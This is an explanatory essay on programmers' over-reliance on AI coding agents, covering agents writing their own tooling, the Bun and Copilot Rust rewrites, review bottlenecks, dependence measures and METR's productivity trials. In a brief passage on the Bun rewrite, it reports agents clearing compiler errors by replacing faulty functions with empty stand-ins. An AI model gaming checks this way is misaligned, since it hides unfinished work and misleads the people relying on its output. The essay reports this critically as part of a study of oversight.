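# Over-reliance on AI for programming and for building programming tools

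## The argument in outline and the tools it concerns

Over-reliance on AI in programming means accepting AI-written code that is wrong, or relying on AI so much that one could no longer notice when it is wrong. Researchers have studied the same problem with autopilots, medical software and other automation for decades. Programming adds a complication, because programmers also use AI to build the tools that they and the AI use to build everything else. The concern is that this loop produces much more software while hiding how much people depend on AI, and that it weakens the skill, understanding and checking they need to catch the AI's errors.

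In September 2026, more than 40% of proposed code changes on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, started as an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub data reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), based on the programming-tool maker's survey of more than 15,000 developers, found that by the middle of the year 90% of professional developers were using such agents at work at least weekly, and 68% daily.

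### One change, from request to running program

Suppose an online shop has a bug that applies a discount twice when a customer enters the code twice. The owner asks a programmer to fix it.

The programmer opens the source code, the text in which people write programs, and looks for the part that calculates the price of an order. The fix may be a single line that checks whether the order already has a discount. Much of the code around it comes from libraries, collections of ready-made code that other people maintain and that the programmer has probably never read. The shop's program uses them for tasks such as reading a date or encrypting a card number.

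A processor cannot run source code directly. A compiler translates it into instructions that the processor can run, and reports an error if the code breaks the rules of the language. Most programs also need a runtime, which is software that supports a program while it runs, for example by allocating and reclaiming memory. In some languages the runtime also does the translating, and the programmer never sees a separate compiling step. The software for a shop of any size consists of hundreds of files, so hardly anyone runs the compiler by hand. A build system works out which files a change affects, compiles them in the right order with the right versions of the libraries, and packages the result.

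Nobody yet knows whether the new version of the shop works. A test suite is a set of small programs that each run one piece of the shop and compare the result with the right answer. For example, an order of $100 with a 10% discount should come to $90. The programmer adds a test in which the customer enters the discount code twice and the total should still be $90, not $81, then runs the whole suite in case the fix broke something else. If every test passes, the shop gave the right answers in the cases someone thought to test.

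Then comes code review, in which a colleague reads the change before the team accepts it. On GitHub, the proposed change is called a pull request, which others can comment on, send back or merge into the program. The colleague may raise something that no test covers, such as whether a customer with two different codes should get both discounts. Once the team merges the change, the build system produces the version that goes to the shop's servers.

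The toolchain consists of the compiler, runtime, build system, tests and review tools and, more recently, coding agents. Each of these is itself a program, with its own source code, libraries and, ideally, reviewers. Some compilers are self-hosting, which means they can compile their own source code. A fault in the toolchain can spread to the programs built with it. One shop loses money if its discount check is wrong, but if the compiler mistranslates such checks, every program it compiles may have the fault, and a careful reader of those programs' source code will find nothing wrong.

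### Models and agents

An AI model that writes code takes in text and produces text. If the programmer describes the discount bug, the model can suggest a corrected line, but the programmer still has to copy it into the file, compile it and test it. A coding agent can also do those steps. It consists of a model and a fairly ordinary program around it, called a harness, that reads files, edits them and runs commands. *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its agent, describes the pair as "models that reason and tools that act".

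The model and the harness work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's agent. The harness first assembles a long text containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current folder and what the agent may do there, and finally the user's request. It sends this text to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the text and sends it all back. The loop ends when the model replies with a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls. When the text becomes too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces it with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a session can get lost that way.

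For the shop, the programmer might write the test for the double discount, watch it fail, and tell the agent to fix the failing tests. Anthropic's guide uses the same request as its example and lists six likely steps: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the agent's draft then becomes a pull request and goes through the same review as any other. At this stage the programmer may not have looked at the line that changed.

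Before that review, a person can step in at one other point, action approval, which means allowing or refusing a step that the agent asks to take, such as running a command. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user is prompted before file edits and shell commands. Recent versions instead start interactive sessions in an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it labels as risky, without asking the user. File edits are easy to reverse because the harness first saves a copy of each file, but it has no such copy of a remote database.

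Agents also do more without human input than they used to. Anthropic (2025) found that when its own staff used Claude Code, the agent completed around 20 actions before it needed human input, up from about 10 six months earlier.

### Use, reliance and over-reliance

Many people use AI for programming without over-relying on it. One engineer Anthropic interviewed used Claude only in ways that let them fully understand what it was doing, so they had a decent chance of noticing any mistakes it made.

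Reliance begins when someone acts on an AI tool's output without working out the answer independently. Another engineer at the company admitted to not being very familiar with Linux or Git (a program that tracks versions of code), and used Claude to make up for the lack of experience. This may be sensible, since the engineer said that most of the problems were not difficult.

Reliance on AI becomes over-reliance when the output is wrong and the person accepts it anyway. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole. They treat over-reliance as a behaviour, not a feeling, so a programmer who distrusts the AI but merges its faulty code anyway has still over-relied. The opposite mistake is under-reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*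 (2026) defines as rejecting correct advice.

Counting how often people accept an AI's output does not separate good reliance from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that users who accept everything from an accurate system will do well even though they are merely complying. The second half of the definition at the start therefore covers people who have not yet accepted a wrong line but rely on AI so much that they would not notice one.

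Some of the software students in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) seem to have lost their understanding of their own code, then leaned harder on AI to fix the bugs they ran into. When asked about verification, one participant described consulting a second AI model, which kept giving similar answers to the first. Both models may have been right, but a student in that position could hardly tell.

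Dependence differs from over-reliance. It is the share of current output that would disappear without the AI. A team could depend on AI for nine tenths of its code and still check every line properly. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a particular instance, from overdependence, a long-running habit of letting the system replace one's own judgment and learning. They write that either can occur without the other, though each can contribute to the other.

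### The argument

Different researchers have argued for different steps of what follows. Joined together, the steps are these:

1. AI raises output more when people use it to build tools than when they use it once, because each tool helps make the next.
2. Dependence on AI grows along with that output, and output figures do not show it.
3. People who rely on AI lose, or never gain, the skill and the understanding of their own programs that they need to judge its work.
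4. Their checking weakens as the volume of AI-written code grows.
5. Machine checks cannot fully replace the human ones.
6. Flaws can pass from one generation of tools to the next.

The conclusion is that people may come to rely on AI so much that they can no longer detect or undo its errors, even while the figures still look good.

The argument depends on some premises more than others. Errors get through only if human and machine checking both fail. Either lost skill or the volume of code is enough to make human checking fail, since programmers who can't judge code won't benefit from more time to read it, and even skilled ones will start to skim if there is ten times as much. But someone who thinks machines can do all the checking can accept nearly every other premise without worrying much. The premise that tools inherit flaws matters mostly for whether people can undo errors. A team can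 patch a fault in one shop's code in an afternoon, but a fault in a tool that helped to build other tools may outlast the version it started in.

The loop in the first premise certainly exists. In early 2026, the head of Claude Code said the agent was writing about 90% of its own code (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution*). That alone does not show that each round speeds up the next. Anthropic's survey of 132 engineers and researchers offers some support on a smaller scale. Respondents estimated that 27% of their AI-assisted work would not have happened otherwise, and one mentioned building small tools that speed up other tasks.

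Agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, and GitHub describes the agents it can detect as a minimum. EconoTimes notes that these output figures do not measure the quality or usefulness of the software. They also do not show whether the developers could have written the code themselves.

At least one randomized experiment has tested how AI affects skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete tasks with a library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. The experiment was short, used a chat assistant rather than an agent, and tested whether people gain a skill, not whether experts lose one they already have. Still, the quiz covered debugging and code reading, so relying on AI may erode the skills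 people need to supervise it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) describes students who lacked the knowledge to spot errors in complex code and committed code that appeared to work. The errors came out only when the program ran.

The evidence on how professionals check AI-generated code is more mixed. Firms rely on these checks. Google put the share of its new code that was generated by AI and approved by engineers at 75% in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, by Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026), reports a survey of 137 software professionals in Bangladesh. In it, 89.8% said they regularly verified AI-generated code, though people tend to give flattering answers to such questions.

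Chen and Stratton (2026) provide better evidence against the fourth premise in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, which analyzes 300 million work events at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revisions. Reviewers do not appear to have been approving code without checking it. But reviews could also have taken longer because there was more to read or fix. Rojas reports that 87% of agent-started pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of those without a detected agent. Neither figure measures the catch rate, the share of faults that reviewers find.

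In the shop example, suppose the agent gets the discount rule wrong and writes that mistake into both the code and the test. The test then passes and the error goes unnoticed. If the agent is working on a build system or its own next version, a similar mistake can affect whatever people build with it later.

The main opposing view is that programmers have always handed the lower layers of their work to tools, such as the compilers that spared them from writing machine instructions, and were better off for it. Machine checking can also be better than human checking, since a test suite runs every case every time. Ibrahim and colleagues consider a version of the first point, about calculators. Losing some speed at mental arithmetic may matter little, because the tool is highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. They doubt that this applies to language models,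 which they did not find reliably correct across the much broader range of abilities people hand to them. That was in 2025, and models have become much better at programming since, so this reply is probably weaker now where a machine can check the result.

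## How gains compound when AI builds programming tools

The idea that tools help people make better tools is much older than AI that can program. Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who led the invention of the computer mouse, built a research programme on it in the 1960s. He thought an organisation should improve both its work and the way it makes improvements. In the online shop, the ordinary work is selling things. The programmers improve that work when they fix the discount bug, and someone who gives them a faster test suite improves the way they make such fixes. Engelbart wanted the people who build such tools to be their first users, so that each tool would speed up work on the next, an approach he called bootstrapping.

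If an agent fixes the discount bug in ten minutes instead of an afternoon, the shop's programmer saves that time once, and the next bug takes as long as it would have anyway. If the agent instead builds a program that finds the code responsible for any wrong price, every later pricing bug takes less time to fix. The gain compounds if that program also shortens the work of building the next tool.

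People still decide what to build and whether the result is good. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, distinguishes this arrangement from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic writes that AI has not reached that point. It thinks AI companies are probably heading for compounding gains, with humans still setting the direction.

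### Programs that build themselves

Self-hosting compilers were an early case of a tool that helps make its own next version. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) traces them to a compiler for the Lisp language that Hart and Levin wrote at MIT in 1962. A compiler written in the language it compiles can't run until something has translated it, so its makers first run it with another tool that already handles the language and have it translate its own source code. From then on, each version can compile the next.

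Suppose that version 2 of a compiler produces programs that run 10% faster. Version 1 has to compile version 2 the first time, so version 2 itself still runs at the old speed. Once version 2 has compiled its own source code, the compiler runs 10% faster too, and its makers benefit in all their later work. Compiling it again changes nothing, because the same translation of the same text gives the same result, so any further speedup requires a new idea.

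Monperrus, a professor at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tried something similar with a coding agent. He first had a language model write a 926-word specification, a statement of what a program must do, for a small agent. It covers how a user starts the agent, how the agent should handle long conversations and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results. He then told Claude Code to implement the specification in a single file, and it produced a working agent that he did not have to edit. When he gave the new agent the same specification and instruction, it wrote another agent. Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they met the specification.

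In his notation, s is the specification and F(s, a) is the program that agent a writes from it:

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, a shorter account of the experiment, Monperrus treats two agents as equivalent if they pass the same tests against the specification. By that standard, agent₁ is as good as agent₀ and agent₂ should be no different, so the series settles at the first step.

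The experiment demonstrates reproduction without improvement. Gains compound only if each agent is better than the last at building agents, and agent₁ was no better than agent₀. The new agents were also only new harnesses around an existing language model. Monperrus found that only recent models could do the task; earlier or smaller ones wrote code that did not run or did the wrong thing. He leaves open whether the method works for much longer specifications. The company StrongDM has published a specification of about 34,900 words for a similar project, which he takes as a sign that the method can work, though he expects checking to get harder.

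Even so, harnesses now look easy to replace. Monperrus concludes that programmers should review the specification and treat the code as something they can regenerate at any time. An engineer can read the 926-word specification in under five minutes, so this would save a lot of reviewing, provided the specification covers everything that matters and the code follows it.

### How much of their own code agents write

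Commercial agents write far more than a single file of their own code. Like Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex was writing most of its own code, according to its product lead in late 2025. This happened quickly. In 2025 a GitHub employee wrote in an online discussion, *GitHub Copilot Coding Agent*, that GitHub's agent was only the fifth-largest contributor to its own code.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for a whole company. Before Anthropic released Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code. By May 2026 the share was more than 80%, counting lines merged into production that the company can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

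In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. (The same piece elsewhere uses 2021 to 2025 as the baseline, but 2024 is easier to interpret because output per engineer was flat until then and began to climb during 2025.) Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their value. If an agent writes 200 lines where a person would have written 50, the figure rises even though the software does no more.

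Anthropic also polled 130 employees from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the real effect to have been somewhat smaller, partly because earlier research had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells the model. Neither number is strong evidence, but even a doubling of output would be a large gain.

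Neither figure shows whether the gains compound. They compound only if the AI improves something used in the next round of development, and one of Anthropic's tests comes close to measuring this. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. Still, the task is a small version of work that goes into building the next Claude.

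### Two rewrites of agent software

Claude Code runs on Bun, a runtime for JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Anthropic adopted Bun for this in July 2025 and bought the company behind it that December (Willison, 2026). Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and the team kept having to fix crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in doing so. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

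In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common Zig patterns, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the method on 3 files before moving on to all 1,448. One Claude instance wrote each translation, and two others, which saw only the change and not the first instance's reasoning, looked for reasons it was wrong. A fourth then applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 instances were working at once.

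At first none of the new code worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner divided them among the agents. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, until he changed their instructions. The code then had to pass Bun's test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version as it had tested the Zig one. Sumner merged the rewrite 11 days after he started, once every test passed on all six kinds of machine that Bun supports.

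He estimates that the rewrite cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year. But he also writes that the team would never have spent that year on it and would have kept fixing the bugs one by one. The gain is therefore the value of a Rust version of Bun, which may be more or less than a year's salary for three engineers.

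Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, objects that $165,000 leaves out the test machines, the time of Anthropic's staff and all the work after the merge. He suggests that the total could be near $800,000, but this assumes a cost of $10,000 a day. He is right that work remained after the merge. The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out 14 weeks later, on August 20. By July, Sumner had counted 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked an assumption also added a file to a list. Rust removes checks of that kind from the finished program, so the file was no longer added.

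This is a closed loop only if Claude Code runs on the code that Claude wrote. Sumner writes that it has done so since a version released on June 17. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) examined the copy on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files and the number of a Bun version that had not yet had a stable release. So Claude, working through Claude Code, rewrote the runtime that Claude Code now uses.

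The measured benefit to the coding agent is modest. Typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds. Bun (2026) reports in its release announcement that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, but attributes this to changes in how Bun manages memory and schedules work, not to the switch to Rust itself. Users of a coding agent probably spend far more time waiting for the model and the tests than for the runtime, so neither change would make building the next tool much faster.

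A better sign of compounding is that Sumner ran his 64 Claudes with dynamic workflows, a feature of Claude Code. He writes that he would otherwise have had to build his own harness, so an existing tool that agents had largely written saved work on a much larger one.

GitHub's rewrite is an even more direct case, because it replaced an agent's own harness. The Copilot runtime manages sessions, tools and model calls for GitHub's coding agent. The team wanted to move it from TypeScript to Rust so that it could run inside other programs. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) presents this as a rewrite that was not affordable before agents. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that he spent roughly three weeks on the project. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports his estimate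 that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

GitHub took a slower route than Sumner, replacing one component at a time over about 14.5 weeks. It shipped 135 releases during the migration, so users ran a mixture of old and new code. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that in GitHub's benchmarks the new runtime was 3 to 6 times faster than the old one when run as a separate program, and 6 to 21 times faster when run inside another program. As with Bun, these speedups are for the harness, not the whole agent.

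Colleagues reviewed Toub's work, but Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. The size of the pull requests may help explain why. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128, an average of more than 6,000 lines each.

Both projects suited AI unusually well. Engineer's Codex points out that in a rewrite the old program serves as a specification, although agents tend to miss undocumented behaviour. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* lists Sumner's other advantages as close knowledge of the code, an extremely thorough test suite and a large budget. A team inventing a new tool has no old version to compare it with. The two rewrites are therefore good evidence that agents can rebuild their own tools, but weaker evidence of how fast they can invent better ones.

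### How large the multiplier could be

A simple model from economics helps to show how much compounding could add. Let Y be a team's output of software, K its stock of tools and L the work its people do. A stands for how productive the team is with a given amount of tools and labour, so a better AI model raises A. Then:

Y = A · K^s · L^(1−s)

The number s, between 0 and 1, measures how much tools matter. If s is 0.3, then 1% more tools gives about 0.3% more output. Now suppose the team always puts the same share of its output into tools, so that K = kY for some fixed k. Substituting this for K gives:

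Y = A · (kY)^s · L^(1−s)

Y now appears on both sides, because output depends on tools and tools depend on output. Dividing both sides by Y^s and then taking the power 1/(1−s) gives the long-run level:

Y = A^(1/(1−s)) · k^(s/(1−s)) · L

With s = 0.3, the exponent on A is about 1.43. If A doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7. The value 0.3 is an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured s for teams that use coding agents.

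The extra 0.7 builds up over several rounds. When A doubles, output immediately doubles with the team's existing tools. The team can then support twice as many tools, which raises output to about 2.46 times its original level. That increase supports more tools, which raises output to 2.62 times the original level, then 2.67. Each round adds less than the one before, and the total levels off just below 2.7.

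So the gain compounds but eventually levels off. For output to keep growing, the team needs further improvements in A, such as better models, and the loop amplifies each one. The size of the gain is very sensitive to s. At s = 0.5, doubling A eventually multiplies output by 4, and at s = 0.9 by about 1,000. As s approaches 1, which roughly corresponds to the fully autonomous case, human work drops out of the formula and the multiplier has no upper limit.

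The model also makes the generous assumption that more tools can always make up for scarce human labour. In the formula, a team that is short of people to check its code can build more tools instead.

### Why review becomes the bottleneck

Some work may not speed up when the tools improve. Suppose that human review used to take 20% of the time needed for a change. AI makes everything else 8 times faster, but a person still reads each change at the old pace. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 30, with 20 hours of review and 10 hours of everything else, so the team is about 3.3 times faster overall. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the 20 hours of review would remain, and the team could never be more than 5 times faster.

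The part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports running into this limit, with human code review becoming a new bottleneck as its staff produce more code.

Review took one fifth of the team's time before the AI arrived and takes two thirds afterwards, even though nobody reviews more slowly. A manager who cuts review therefore saves a larger share of the team's time than before. The table uses the same invented starting point and shows the team's overall speed compared with before the AI arrived.

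| Speed of everything except review | Full review | Half the review time | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1× | 1.1× | 1.25× |
| 8 times faster | 3.3× | 5× | 10× |
| 16 times faster | 4× | 6.7× | 20× |
| Instant | 5× | 10× | No limit |

Without AI, halving the review time would have made the team only about 11% faster, which is hardly worth the risk of more bugs. With AI that works 8 times faster, halving it makes the team 50% faster, as fast as it would be with full review and an AI that works instantly. Cutting review therefore becomes far more tempting to a manager who wants more output, and more so with every improvement in the AI. The table leaves out the cost of the faults that get through, which tends to come later and out of someone else's budget.

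The actual pressure could be stronger or weaker than this. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents, which would worsen the bottleneck. But a good test suite can reduce a reviewer's work, and Anthropic now also uses Claude to automatically review proposed changes before they merge. If such checks catch the problems people would have caught, shortening human review does little harm.

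Bun illustrates what can happen when agents produce changes faster than a project can absorb them. Lockwood counted 1,277 open pull requests from Bun's automated account on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27. Since the tests for each one took 40 minutes or more, he calculated that running them one after another would take 86 days, so machines can be a bottleneck too. Shortly before the August release, Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, found more than 5,000 open pull requests from all contributors. He quotes Sumner as saying that most of Bun's pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". Some of the open pull requests may be duplicates or unneeded, so their number does not measure how much useful work is waiting, but a person or a program still has to decide which ones are worth merging.

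Sumner had already faced this problem with the rewrite, which added just over a million lines. Assuming a fairly brisk pace of 500 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or roughly a working year, to read it all, which would have used up most of the time the agents had saved. He read a lot of the code next to the Zig original. For the rest, he checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies, and when something went wrong he corrected the process that produced the code instead of the code itself.

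## Dependence and why output figures do not show it

The gains described so far are the difference between what people made before they had AI and what they make now. Measuring dependence requires knowing what the same people would make today if they lost access to AI. Few teams know this, because they seldom have a reason to work without AI once they have it.

### What withdrawal would cost

Suppose a team of programmers built 100 features of equal size a year before it had AI, and now builds 180 a year with it. Its members have since forgotten some of what they knew, so without AI they would now build only 80.

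The output figures show a gain of 80%, from 100 units to 180. If the AI disappeared, output would drop to 80. The team's dependence is the share of its current output that it would lose, which is 100 of 180 units, or 56%. Of those 100 units, 80 are the gain from AI, and the other 20 are work the team could once do unaided but no longer can.

With B for output before AI, Y for output now with AI and W for output now without it, the loss splits like this:

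(Y − W) / Y = (Y − B) / Y + (B − W) / Y

100/180 = 80/180 + 20/180

Output figures include B and Y but not W, which is what a team could still do without AI. The four teams in the table all increased their output from 100 to 180 and differ only in W.

| Output now without AI | Gain in the output figures | Loss on withdrawal | Gain a trial would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 (the team learned from the AI) | 80% | 33% | 50% |
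| 100 (no change in skill) | 80% | 44% | 80% |
| 80 (some skill lost) | 80% | 56% | 125% |
| 20 (most skill lost) | 80% | 89% | 800% |

The last column reflects how AI tools are usually tested. People work with and without the tool during the same few months, so the trial compares 180 with W rather than with the earlier 100. The more skill people have lost, the better the AI looks, even though the tool is the same in every row.

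In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one of them is building any skill, and that the difference appears when they have to work without AI. Evidence Yao cites from other professions suggests that people who use AI can both lose skills and gain them. After doctors began using AI to help spot growths during colonoscopies, their detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it.

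How much people use AI is a poor guide to how much they depend on it. Amazon shut down an internal leaderboard of AI use because employees were running agents excessively to climb it, according to The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026). Amazon could presumably have stopped those runs and lost almost nothing. Someone who asks an AI one question a week may depend on it more, if the question concerns a part of the program that no person understands. In a Google survey, 90% of technology professionals said they use AI at work, but a survey of use can't show how much they depend on it.

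Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, which reports that survey, also gives a reason to doubt that the whole rise from B to Y comes from AI. In data that the company Multitudes collected on more than 500 developers, engineers merged 27.2% more pull requests but also submitted 19.6% more work outside their usual hours, so some of the extra output may just be extra labour. The data do not prove that AI caused either change.

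### How long the AI would have to be missing

An obvious worry about dependence is that the service might go down. If the AI is missing for a fraction f of the time, the team in the example makes on average:

180 × (1 − f) + 80 × f = 180 − 100f

This stays above the old 100 unless f exceeds 0.8, so the team would produce less than before only if the AI were unavailable more than four working days in five. Even if nobody could work during an outage, the threshold would be 44%.

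Actual downtime is far below that. Outage.Report's *Is Claude down?* counted 17 incidents in the 12 months to August 2026, with about 14 hours of downtime, or 0.16% of the year. The count is rough because the tracker relies on user reports. If all 14 hours fell within the team's 2,000 working hours that year, its output would drop from 180 to 179.3.

Losing the AI for good is worse, since the team then makes 80 units a year where it used to make 100. Even so, the team can still come out ahead if we count only units produced. Three years at 180 put it 240 units ahead of where it would have been without the AI. At a shortfall of 20 a year, that lead would last 12 years, or longer if people relearn what they forgot.

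The count does not include the upkeep that software needs. In three years the team has written 540 units of software instead of the 300 it would have written without AI, and customers use all of it. If fixing faults and closing security holes in that much code takes 90 units of work a year, a team that can do only 80 cannot keep it running, let alone add to it. A lasting loss of AI tools does the most harm to teams that have built more software than they can maintain without them.

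The effect of losing AI also depends on whether others lose it at the same time. If a team loses it, the owner can hire another team that still has it, unless everyone loses it on the same day. In that case, the few people who work well without AI are suddenly in great demand. Repairing the models may also be harder, because the engineers at AI companies write most of their own code with the models that have failed.

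Unlike an outage, unnoticed errors leave the output figure at 180. Suppose that a faulty unit is worth nothing and takes three units of work to put right later. Each fault then loses the team four units in all, so one extra faulty unit in nine (11%) wipes out the whole gain from AI, even for a team that could do without its AI for most of the year. The factor of three is invented, but the threshold is far below 80% for any plausible amount of repair work.

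### Price as a partial withdrawal

A supplier can also take away some of the benefit by charging more. Before adopting AI, the team would have paid at most 80 units' worth a year for it, because that was the entire gain. Now it would pay up to 100, because without AI its output would fall from 180 to 80. If the price is 90, the team keeps 90. It goes on paying because that is more than the 80 it would make without AI. But it kept 100 before it used AI, so it is worse off even though its output figures still show a gain of 80%.

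Competition ought to prevent this as long as the team can easily switch to another supplier. A change of ownership raises a similar problem. When Anthropic bought Bun, the makers of any rival coding agent that ran on it came to rely on a competitor. They could carry on with their own copy of Bun because its source code is public, but a team that relies on Claude could not do the same, since nobody outside Anthropic has a copy of it.

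The Next Web relays a report that Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in the first four months of the year. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said the spending had not led to a measurable increase in projects or productivity. Uber might be able to cut back without losing much, but the lack of a measurable increase does not establish that. A firm that still produces 100 units of output with AI may now be able to produce only 80 without it. It would then depend on AI even though its output had not risen.

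### METR's two trials

METR, a research group that studies what AI systems can do, ran the trials that come closest to measuring W for experienced programmers. The first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Fixing the tasks in advance matters because people with AI might otherwise split their work into smaller pieces and appear to finish more.

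Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%.

The slowdown result is now dated. It came from early-2025 models used on large, demanding projects that the developers knew extremely well, and Becker and colleagues warned that later models might speed up work in the same setting. Their finding about belief is more useful here. If people take 19% longer with a tool, losing it would raise their output, so their dependence on it is negative. Yet these developers would have said they'd be slower without it, so asking people how much they depend on AI is evidently not a good way to find out.

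METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with better tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

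METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once, or did something unrelated while an agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, because developers withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

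### What the refusals show

In METR's second trial, 57 developers agreed to work without AI on randomly chosen tasks. Their participation contradicts The Next Web's report that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. It also counts against the milder explanation of the trial's problems that Bowley (2026) gives in *METR’s developer productivity research*, that developers have become so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. Bowley rightly objects, however, to posts that presented the trial as proof of an 18% boost.

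The refusals are still real. One developer told METR about avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If that estimate is right, losing AI would cut the developer's output on such tasks by 90%, which is a very high dependence. But the whole drop may be lost gain from AI rather than lost skill. If the tasks would also have taken 20 hours in 2021, the developer has forgotten nothing and prefers the faster way. Another participant compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. That comparison also fits a preference for speed, since people who get used to Uber can usually still walk.

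A pay cut also makes the refusals harder to interpret. METR had lowered pay from $150 an hour to $50, which it thinks probably added to the refusals, though it attributes most of them to higher expectations of AI. Because pay was hourly, the developer would have earned $1,000 for the 20-hour version of that task and $100 for the 2-hour version, so lower earnings from METR don't explain the reluctance. But anyone who values their time at more than $50 an hour loses by spending 18 extra hours on a task.

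So the refusals are decent evidence that many developers expect to lose a lot by working without AI, but weak evidence that they have lost any ability. Offering some of them $50 and others $150 would show how much their reluctance depends on pay. Detecting lost ability would require knowing how fast the same people did similar work before. METR has timed ten developers without AI in both trials, but the trials were only a few months apart and the developers chose their own tasks.

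### When people lost access without choosing to

A ban or an outage takes AI away even from people who would never volunteer to give it up. The largest case so far is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which the authorities imposed on 31 March 2023 over privacy concerns. OpenAI restored access four weeks later.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used the ban to study 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal. They compared the change in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same weeks, to cancel out anything that affected all three. They argue that a sudden loss gives a cleaner measurement than a tool's gradual spread, because early adopters may differ from late ones in skill or motivation, while a ban reaches everyone on the same day.

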